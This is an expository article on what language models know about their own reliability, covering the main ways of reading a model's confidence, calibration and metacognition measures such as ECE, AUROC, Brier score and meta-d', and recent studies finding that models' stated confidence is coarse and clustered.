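# Limits of language models' knowledge of their own reliability

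## What it means for a language model to know how reliable it is

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and answer questions on almost any subject. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one, so people who rely on a model need to know how likely an answer is to be right. The model can help by stating how sure it is, declining to answer, or looking something up. How useful this is depends on how well the model's confidence tracks whether its answers are right.

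Psychologists use the term metacognition for the ability to monitor one's own knowledge or thinking and use the result to decide what to do. A system could in principle have metacognition without being conscious, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The question here is the functional one of what information a model has about its own reliability and what it does with that information.

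### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of fifty tokens takes fifty such rounds. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

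$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the favourite.

In the first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token. This training rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. Post-training, which includes training on human feedback, then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner, including when it hedges and when it refuses. It also shifts probability towards outputs that earned a reward, so the probabilities may no longer match the frequencies as well.

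Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads that reasoning when it produces the answer, which may be nearly decided by then. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found that models that reasoned first tended to put nearly all their probability on a single final answer. That probability would not show whether the model had come close to choosing a different answer earlier in its reasoning.

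A language model has no direct way to read and report its own token probabilities, because they come out of its last layer and only the chosen token goes back in. Ackerman thinks it plausible that models have access to an earlier internal signal that correlates with the probabilities, but experiments would have to establish this.

### Monitoring and control

The standard account of metacognition comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided the mind into an object-level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which keeps an up-to-date model of how that work is going. The meta-level receives information from the object-level (monitoring) and starts, continues or stops activity there (control).

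A student preparing for an exam judges how well she knows each item (monitoring) and decides whether to keep studying it or move on (control). In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, researchers told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. The students later recalled 49% of the items. Stopping when sure is a sensible rule, but it depends on accurate monitoring.

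For a language model, monitoring means judging how likely it is to be right, and control means acting on that judgement by answering, abstaining, checking or delegating. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests built on this framework, allows for a system that has accurate information about its errors but does not act on it. It also allows for one that applies a blanket policy without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that refused every medical question would look cautious, but its refusals would not show which questions it could have answered correctly. Van Duijn and colleagues consider the evidence for control in language models thinner than the evidence for monitoring.

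Nelson and Narens treated what people say about their own minds as data to explain. They approached these reports as a specialist in optics approaches a telescope, studying where it distorts instead of trusting the picture. The same approach seems right for a model's statement that it is 90% sure. The statement is a piece of behaviour, and we can check it against results without first deciding whether it describes anything inside the model.

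Writers on language models use the term "metacognition" more loosely than psychologists do. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that it often refers to a model reviewing and revising its output. Revision can improve an answer even if the model cannot tell how good its first attempt was, so it is weak evidence of metacognition in the sense used here.

Knowing an answer also differs from knowing that one knows it and from knowing which answer one will give. A model might know who wrote a novel but be no more confident in that answer than in its wrong ones. It might also be rightly sure that it can answer a question without knowing in advance what its answer will be, which Ackerman compares to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. To test whether models can anticipate their answers, Ackerman told them that their earlier answer to a question, which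 they could not see, was wrong, and asked for a different one. A model can reliably avoid its old answer only if it can anticipate what it would have said. The models that did well on this test were often not the ones that did well at judging whether they could answer, which suggests that these are separate skills.

### Four places to read a model's confidence

One question from the experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The model chooses between (1) Linus Pauling, (2) Michael Sugeno, (3) Kazuo Tanaka and (4) Golden Gate, and the right answer is Sugeno. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented unless a source is cited.

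**Token probability.** Right after "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to each of the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose it gives 0.98 to Sugeno and 0.02 to Tanaka. These probabilities can overstate how likely the model is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues found that they had to divide the scores of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 4.1 to make its probabilities match how often it was right. The same division would turn 98 against 2 into roughly 72 against 28. When the model answers in free text, the probability is also spread over "Sugeno", "Professor Sugeno" and every other wording of the same answer. A low probability may then reflect the choice of wordings more than any doubt about the person.

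**Output consistency** is how often a model gives the same answer when it is asked the same question repeatedly with random sampling on. If it answers Sugeno in fifteen of twenty runs, its consistency is 75%. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) points to a similar theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure to the extent that the candidate answers they generate agree. If the model answers with a single token and the prompt never changes, repetition adds little, since the share of 2s approaches the probability of 2. Consistency becomes a separate source of information when the model reasons before answering, because each run can take a different path. It measures only agreement, so a model that answers Tanaka in nineteen of twenty runs is highly consistent even though Tanaka is wrong.

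**Verbal confidence** is a model's own statement of how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to choose among ten levels running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Other researchers ask for a number along with the answer. Either way, the model produces the statement like any other text, so habits of phrasing from training can affect it.

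A model's choices can indicate how confident it is. Researchers can add a "no answer" option to a four-option multiple-choice question, or let the model pass the question to a teammate, and observe what it chooses. Ackerman took the idea from opt-out tests for animals, which cannot state their confidence. But a choice also depends on how much risk the model will take. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models the same thousand questions with an option to abstain, and the abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. These rates alone don't show that some models were less sure than others, since the models may have required different levels of confidence before answering.

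Researchers also mix these sources. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that reads token probabilities off the confidence statement instead of the answer. The model writes "0." and the researchers look at the probability $P(d)$ of each digit $d$ that could come next. They then compute

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

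which is the average of the confidences the model might have stated. With 60% on the digit 9 and 40% on the digit 8, this gives 0.91, where the stated number would show only the 9.

### Why the readings disagree

The four sources do not agree well enough to be treated as interchangeable measures of one underlying quantity. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence and rescaled token probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models they studied, and that verbal confidence was the poorer guide to which answers were right. Yet each measure helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other. They interpret both as partial readouts of some richer internal state, and found support for this in the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, just before it answered.

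A model's verbal confidence and its token probability sometimes differ because they concern different answers. A prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence may lead the model to a different answer than a prompt that asks for the answer alone. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that two such prompts led to the same option only 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions in African languages. On those questions, verbal confidence was further from actual accuracy than token probability was, while in English the two did about equally well. Changed answers don't fully explain this difference, because part of it remained when both prompts led to the same answer.

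The token probability of a fixed answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five fairly small open models and measured the token probability of each answer after two different texts. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence. The ranking of the answers changed too. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for verbal confidence, which Kim and Kang held fixed, was 70%, better than token probability after the bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt.

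Steyvers and Peters write that studies consistently find token-based measures better than verbal ones at separating right answers from wrong, a claim that appears often in the literature. This may well hold for the usual set-ups, but given Kim and Kang's result, it seems unwise to accept such a ranking without knowing where the researchers read the probability.

### Before the answer and after it

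A confidence judgement can also be prospective, made before the answer ("could I get this right?"), or retrospective, made after it ("did I get this right?"). People can make fairly accurate prospective judgements in less time than recall takes. Nelson and Narens mention quiz shows in which a player has to signal that she can answer before she has recalled anything.

People judge their own accuracy less well before responding than after. In *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016), participants decided whether a suggested word was the solution to an anagram. Their confidence was related to their accuracy in every condition, but less closely when they gave it before responding. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the two kinds of judgement may also draw on different cues.

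When a language model makes a retrospective judgement, its answer is part of the text it reads, so it can check the answer much as it would check anyone else's, which may take no self-knowledge. For a prospective judgement, it has only the question and whatever its internal state adds. Reasoning models complicate this distinction, because "before the answer" could mean before the reasoning or at the end of it. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* by forbidding any working-out before the prospective rating. Across nine models, both that rating and a later one tracked which answers were right. They call the later rating a "judgment of learning", which is a little confusing because Nelson and Narens use that term for a prediction about a future test.

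### Where the question comes from

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mostly before any post-training. They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token and could not be worded in different ways. The largest models were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a probability of, say, 70% were right about 70% of the time. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

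Next they tried retrospective judgements, in which a model answered a question in its own words, then reread both and labelled the answer "True" or "False". They used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. For the largest model, answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. Without examples in the prompt, however, the scores were poorly calibrated and clustered around 50%.

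For prospective judgements, the researchers trained the model to estimate the chance that it knew the answer. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the trained model estimated an 18% chance that it knew. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The model had not been trained on questions with articles attached, so its estimate seems to depend on what it can find in its context as well as what it remembers.

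The paper also contains most of the doubts that later researchers pursued. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and the largest model avoided the new option even when it was correct. Comparing a few concrete options is apparently easier for a model than judging whether any of them is true. A model post-trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration on three different tests.

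They also checked whether the trained estimate might just reflect how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two models with different training data on questions that only one of them got right. One model's estimate averaged 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other did. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 41%. The estimates therefore depended on the model itself, but only slightly.

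These results describe models that are now more than four years old and mostly lacked the post-training and written reasoning of current systems. Later studies have repeated and extended the results, though van Duijn and colleagues' summary is that the outcome varies with the task, the model, the post-training and how researchers elicit confidence. Researchers have since divided the broad question into narrower ones about how fine-grained a model's self-knowledge is, how much it shifts with context and how it compares with a person's. Ackerman found reasons for caution on all three.

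## How self-knowledge is measured

Most measures of a model's self-knowledge start from a count of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It is highly confident in 60 of the right answers and in 15 of the wrong ones.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong | 15 | 15 | 30 |
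| Share right | 80% | 40% | 70% |

The model's high-confidence answers are right twice as often as its other answers, so its confidence carries some information about whether it is right. Researchers measure this in several ways, and different measures can rank the same models differently.

### Calibration

The model in the example is perfectly calibrated if it states 80% for its high-confidence answers and 40% for the rest. If it states 95% and 75% instead, it is overconfident at both levels.

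The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the standard formula

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\bigr|$$

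where $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total. For the overconfident version of the model, this gives 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.20, so its stated confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 70 of 100 answers right and states 70% confidence in every one has an ECE of zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports the ECE of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With the same scores, the ECE was 0.050 using fifteen bins and 0.034 using ten.

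### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measures use terms from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer tells signal from noise. "Type 1" refers to the task itself and "type 2" to judgements about one's own answers. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) defines a type-2 hit as high confidence in a right answer and a type-2 false alarm as high confidence in a wrong one. In the example, the hit rate is 60/70 = 0.86 and the false-alarm rate is 15/30 = 0.50. Both rates matter because a model that is highly confident in every answer has a perfect hit rate.

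If the confidence scale has many levels, each level can serve as the cutoff between high and low confidence, and each cutoff gives a pair of rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cutoff produces a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

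The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model states higher confidence for the right answer in 60 × 15 = 900 pairs and for the wrong answer in 10 × 15 = 150. The other 1,050 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 525) / 2,100 = 0.68. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it would still be 0.68 if the model stated 95% and 75% instead of 80% and 40%. The model that always states 70% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

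*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the AUROC of stated confidence for 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each. The scores ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model from Google, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single score can hide large differences between subjects, but these are hard to detect because strong models make few errors. When Cacioli split the questions into six subject groups, the typical model made about 20 errors in each, leaving few wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

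### Resolution and the Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and the separation of right from wrong in one number. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If the model in the example states 80% and 40%, its score is

$$\frac{60(0.2)^2 + 15(0.8)^2 + 10(0.6)^2 + 15(0.4)^2}{100} = 0.18$$

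This score splits into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let $p_k$ be the confidence the model states for group $k$, $q_k$ the share of that group that is right, $w_k$ the group's share of all answers and $\bar{y}$ the overall accuracy. Within one group, the average squared error is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

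The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong number. The second is the error that would remain even with the right number, because the group contains both right and wrong answers. The average of this second term over all groups equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of accuracy between groups. The whole score is then

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

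Reliability is the weighted average of the squared difference between $p_k$ and $q_k$ over all groups, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$. Resolution is the spread of accuracy between groups, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$, and uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

Despite its name, "reliability" measures calibration error, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence. In the example it is 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.03. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With perfect calibration, reliability is 0, so the score is 0 − 0.03 + 0.21 = 0.18, as before.

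| Confidence the model states | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 40% | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% or 75% | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The overconfident model has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, yet its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the first model's does. Anyone who knows its record can easily correct for the overconfidence by reading 95% as 80% and 75% as 40%. This kind of correction can't help with the model that always states 70%, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

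Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so this model's resolution could be at most 0.21. It would reach that only if no confidence level included both right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau describe a person who rates each of her right answers at 90% and each of her wrong ones at 80%. By their formula, her resolution is already at the maximum, although they write that it would be higher if her ratings were more varied. The formula uses the share of right answers at each rating but not the rating itself, so resolution doesn't show whether higher confidence goes with better or worse answers. If the model in the example swapped its labels and called its better answers "low confidence", its resolution would still be 0.03, but its AUROC would fall to 0.32.

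Brier scores are hard to compare between models of different accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.05 (lower is better), even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) deals with this by comparing different self-ratings from the same model on the same tasks, where the uncertainty term, the part of the score that depends only on accuracy, is identical.

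Ghosh and colleagues found a case in which the less useful measure had the better ECE. They studied five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family and compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070). But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The stated confidence scores, which the researchers had calibrated, mostly stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, as with the model that always states 70%.

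*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds that, in two families of reasoning models, stated confidence is too high and has lower resolution than a probe. The paper also notes that the three parts add up exactly only if confidence hardly varies within a bin. Putting 91% and 99% in the same bin loses some information, and for stated confidence the sum was off by 0.003 to 0.006.

### Why psychologists correct for task performance

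AUROC can rise from one model to the next without the newer model being better at judging itself. In Cacioli's data, it rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had answered wrongly with a confidence of 70 or more, but it was about as confident as the older model on those it still got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 in a different way. It corrected only 35% of the older model's confident errors, but average confidence in the remaining ones fell from 89 to 81.

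Psychologists have a related problem, because AUROC tends to rise as a task gets easier even if the person's ability to judge herself stays the same. Someone who guesses on every two-way question will be right half the time, but only by luck, so no amount of self-knowledge could pick out the right answers. On an easier task, she has more evidence on which to base her confidence. Fleming and Lau therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what task performance allows.

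To measure efficiency, they first need a measure of task performance. Take the task of deciding whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence gives the observer some amount of evidence, which is a single number. Written sentences tend to give higher numbers than spoken ones, and the numbers for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "written" when the evidence is above some cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves is called $d'$ ("d-prime"), and researchers estimate it as

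$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR})$$

HR is the share of written sentences that the observer calls written, FAR is the share of spoken sentences that it calls written, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. These are type-1 rates, so they concern the sentences and not the observer's confidence. The position of the cut-off is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\bigr)$$

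which is zero for an observer with no leaning towards either answer. If the 100 questions in the example were of this kind and the model had no such leaning, HR would be 0.7, FAR would be 0.3 and $d'$ would be 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05.

In theory, this $d'$ determines how good the model's confidence could be. An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the evidence is from the cut-off, because answers based on evidence farther away are more likely to be right. This determines how type-2 hits trade off against type-2 false alarms. With a $d'$ of 1.05, an ideal observer that is confident in 60 of its 70 right answers will also be confident in about 21 of its 30 wrong ones.

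Meta-$d'$ reverses this calculation. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the researchers actually observed. Efficiency is then the ratio of the two:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Suppose the model had been confident in 24 of its wrong answers. An ideal observer whose confidence separated right from wrong answers that poorly would have a $d'$ of only about 0.49, so the M-ratio would be 0.49 / 1.05, or about 0.47. On Fleming and Lau's reading, the confidence ratings would not reflect more than half of the evidence behind the answers.

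In the original example, the model was confident in only 15 wrong answers, fewer than the ideal observer would be. Meta-$d'$ is about 2.0 and the M-ratio about 1.9. Liu and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that confidence is based on information beyond what led to the answer, as when a person notices a slip just after responding.

Whether to make this correction depends on the question being asked. A user deciding which answers to check should look at raw sensitivity, because it doesn't matter to her whether the model flags its errors well due to an easy task or good self-judgment. The correction matters more for claims about the ability itself, such as whether one model has better self-knowledge than another.

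### The dispute over meta-d'

Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that AI researchers should adopt meta-$d'$ wherever it applies. They tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) on three two-way tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it was spoken or written, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5.

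The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence was informative but fell short of the ideal. AUROC largely followed task performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and $d'$. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks while the M-ratio did not differ significantly. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral judging speech and writing. But the two measures mostly agreed when the researchers compared models on the same task, which is the comparison people usually need when choosing a model.

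Cacioli also used M-ratios, but withdrew them. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions that they answered in their own words. A question such as who wrote a novel doesn't present one of two kinds of stimulus, and the model doesn't make a two-way choice, so there are no type-1 hit and false-alarm rates from which to calculate the $d'$ that an M-ratio requires.

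Earlier versions of the paper avoided this problem by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the model's confidence as its response. But then $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both measure, from the same table, how far apart confidence lies for right and wrong answers, so their ratio (the M-ratio) is near 1 however good or bad the model's self-knowledge is. The small remaining differences between models reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. A measure of that spread ranked the models almost exactly as the M-ratio did.

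As a replacement, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator, $H$, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, in bits. The numerator, $I$, is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example, an accuracy of 70% leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. High-confidence answers, which are right 80% of the time, leave 0.72 bits, and low-confidence answers leave 0.97. The weighted average is 0.78, so knowing the confidence removes about 0.10 bits, and the measure is 0.10 / 0.88, or 11%.

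This measure works for any kind of question and doesn't assume bell curves. On trivia questions, Cacioli's four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 when confidence was measured by token probability. Models with higher scores also gained more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions on which they were most confident, with the best scorer gaining 26 percentage points and the worst 17. But the measure ranked the four models exactly as AUROC did, so it is not clear that it adds much in practice. It also can't replace the M-ratio, because it compares a model's confidence with perfect knowledge of its errors rather than with what an ideal observer could have known.

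The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling open-ended answers as right or wrong may break the assumptions behind meta-$d'$, and all three of their own tasks are two-choice. But most of what people ask a language model is not a two-choice question. Liu and colleagues describe one group that converted multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones to allow a similar correction, but the result describes the model's self-knowledge only on the converted questions.

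The M-ratio has also been criticized as a measure of human metacognition, its original use. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people choosing between two options. To check validity, he lowered confidence on a few right answers and raised it on a few wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as valid measures should. However, many of the measures depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent scores when the same people were tested again. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect. Servajean and Servajean cite his work to support the M-ratio as a good default, but note that changing the number of levels on the confidence scale can change the result.

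Mistakes in marking the answers may affect the results as much as the choice of formula. Cacioli's original software often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models are wordier than others. In the uncorrected data, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception. After the correction, this relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

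### Whether a confidence report can be interpreted at all

All these measures rely on a model's confidence varying with the question, but a model might answer "sure" every time. Some people likewise tick "true" throughout a personality questionnaire, so psychologists check for such patterns before interpreting the answers. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes a similar check for language models.

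The check uses the same kind of table as the worked example. In Cacioli's main test, the model answers a question and then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. One rate, $L$, is the share of wrong answers that the model keeps, and the other, $F_p$, is the share of right answers that it withdraws. If the model in the example kept its high-confidence answers and withdrew the rest, $L$ would be 15/30 = 0.50 and $F_p$ would be 10/70 = 0.14. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC follows directly from these rates:

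$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + (1 - L) - F_p}{2} = 0.68$$

A model that keeps every answer has an $L$ of 1 and an $F_p$ of 0, and a model that withdraws every answer has the reverse. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 but need different remedies, so Cacioli reports the two rates separately. The check rejects a signal if the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. Each rejection requires enough data to rule out bad luck. A signal passes only if confidence measurably tracks correctness, because otherwise a model that kept answers at random would often pass.

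Cacioli tested 20 models on 452 two-way questions. Fifteen passed, one failed, and the results for the other four were inconclusive. DeepSeek-R1, the model that failed, withdrew 95% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which looks like blanket confidence, but the check can't confirm this with fewer than 35 errors. The verdicts were not very stable. When Cacioli repeated the check on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

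When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they pass depends on the cutoff between high and low confidence. With a cutoff of 50, 24 of 33 models failed because they almost never stated a lower number. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, at least 28 passed. A rule such as "check any answer below 50%" would therefore flag very few answers from most of these models, even though differences near the top of the scale often help show which answers are more reliable. No cutoff worked for Gemma 3 1B because it stated exactly 100 on 96% of the questions.

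A model can also pass in one format and fail in another. DeepSeek-R1 failed the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated confidence on exam questions had a respectable AUROC of 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the 20 models, results on the two tests were essentially unrelated, so it seems unwise to judge a model's self-knowledge from one format.

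Some self-reports have looked strange because of how the researcher's software processed the answers. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 questions, and the software recorded most of these refusals as confident errors, so an earlier version of Cacioli's paper described the model as more confident when it was wrong. In the *Atlas*, the software filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one in the output, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B. The model's AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, with those values included. Cacioli reports that it rose to 0.80, among the highest of the 33 models, when they were removed.

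## How coarse stated confidence is

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 levels of confidence, but language models use only a few of them. Researchers call this discretisation. If two answers are both rated 95, a user can't tell from the ratings which is more likely to be right, even if the model has some information about that.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) put about 3,100 questions to six models. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

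| Model | Commonest rating | Share of ratings | Right when it gave that rating | Right overall | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% | 15 |

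The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's confidence ratings. The most common value gave users very little information, because answers with that rating were correct only one to four percentage points more often than the model's answers overall.

### How many levels the models really use

A count of distinct values overstates the variety, because most of the values are rare. Entropy takes this into account. If a model gives value $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its ratings, the entropy in bits is

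$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and $2^H$ is the number of equally common values that would have the same entropy. A model that used all 101 values equally often would have an entropy of 6.66 bits. Dai and Wang report between 0.95 bits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 1.88 bits (LLaMA-4 Maverick). Since $2^{0.95}$ is 1.9 and $2^{1.88}$ is 3.7, the models had the equivalent of two to four levels.

These entropies are somewhat too low to fit the other figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common value in 68.4% of ratings and the next two in 23.7%, which leaves 7.9% for the other fourteen. Those shares imply an entropy between about 1.4 and 1.7 bits, equivalent to roughly three levels. The same calculation gives between four and eight levels for LLaMA-4 Maverick, so both models' ratings are still very coarse for a scale of 101 values.

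Ratings can have low entropy and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If a model was right 78% of the time and rated every right answer 100 and every wrong one 0, the entropy of its ratings would be just 0.76 bits. But 21% of the answers Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 100 were wrong. From the figures in the table, about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones were rated 100. Even if its lower ratings had sorted the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6. Dai and Wang report 0.79, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and their exact scores deserve less trust than the general pattern.

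Other researchers have found the same pattern. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review snippets as positive or negative. The model used eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. Ratings clustered similarly in three other classification tasks and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether or not the models reasoned first. Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that Google's open model Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, though it answered fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly.

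Some models are less coarse than this on some sets of questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often at higher ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25, which the prompt had defined as a pure guess, or between 80 and 100. Part of the difference from Dai and Wang's results may come from the questions, because a mix of easy calculations and unknowable facts gives a model more reason to vary its confidence than an ordinary exam does.

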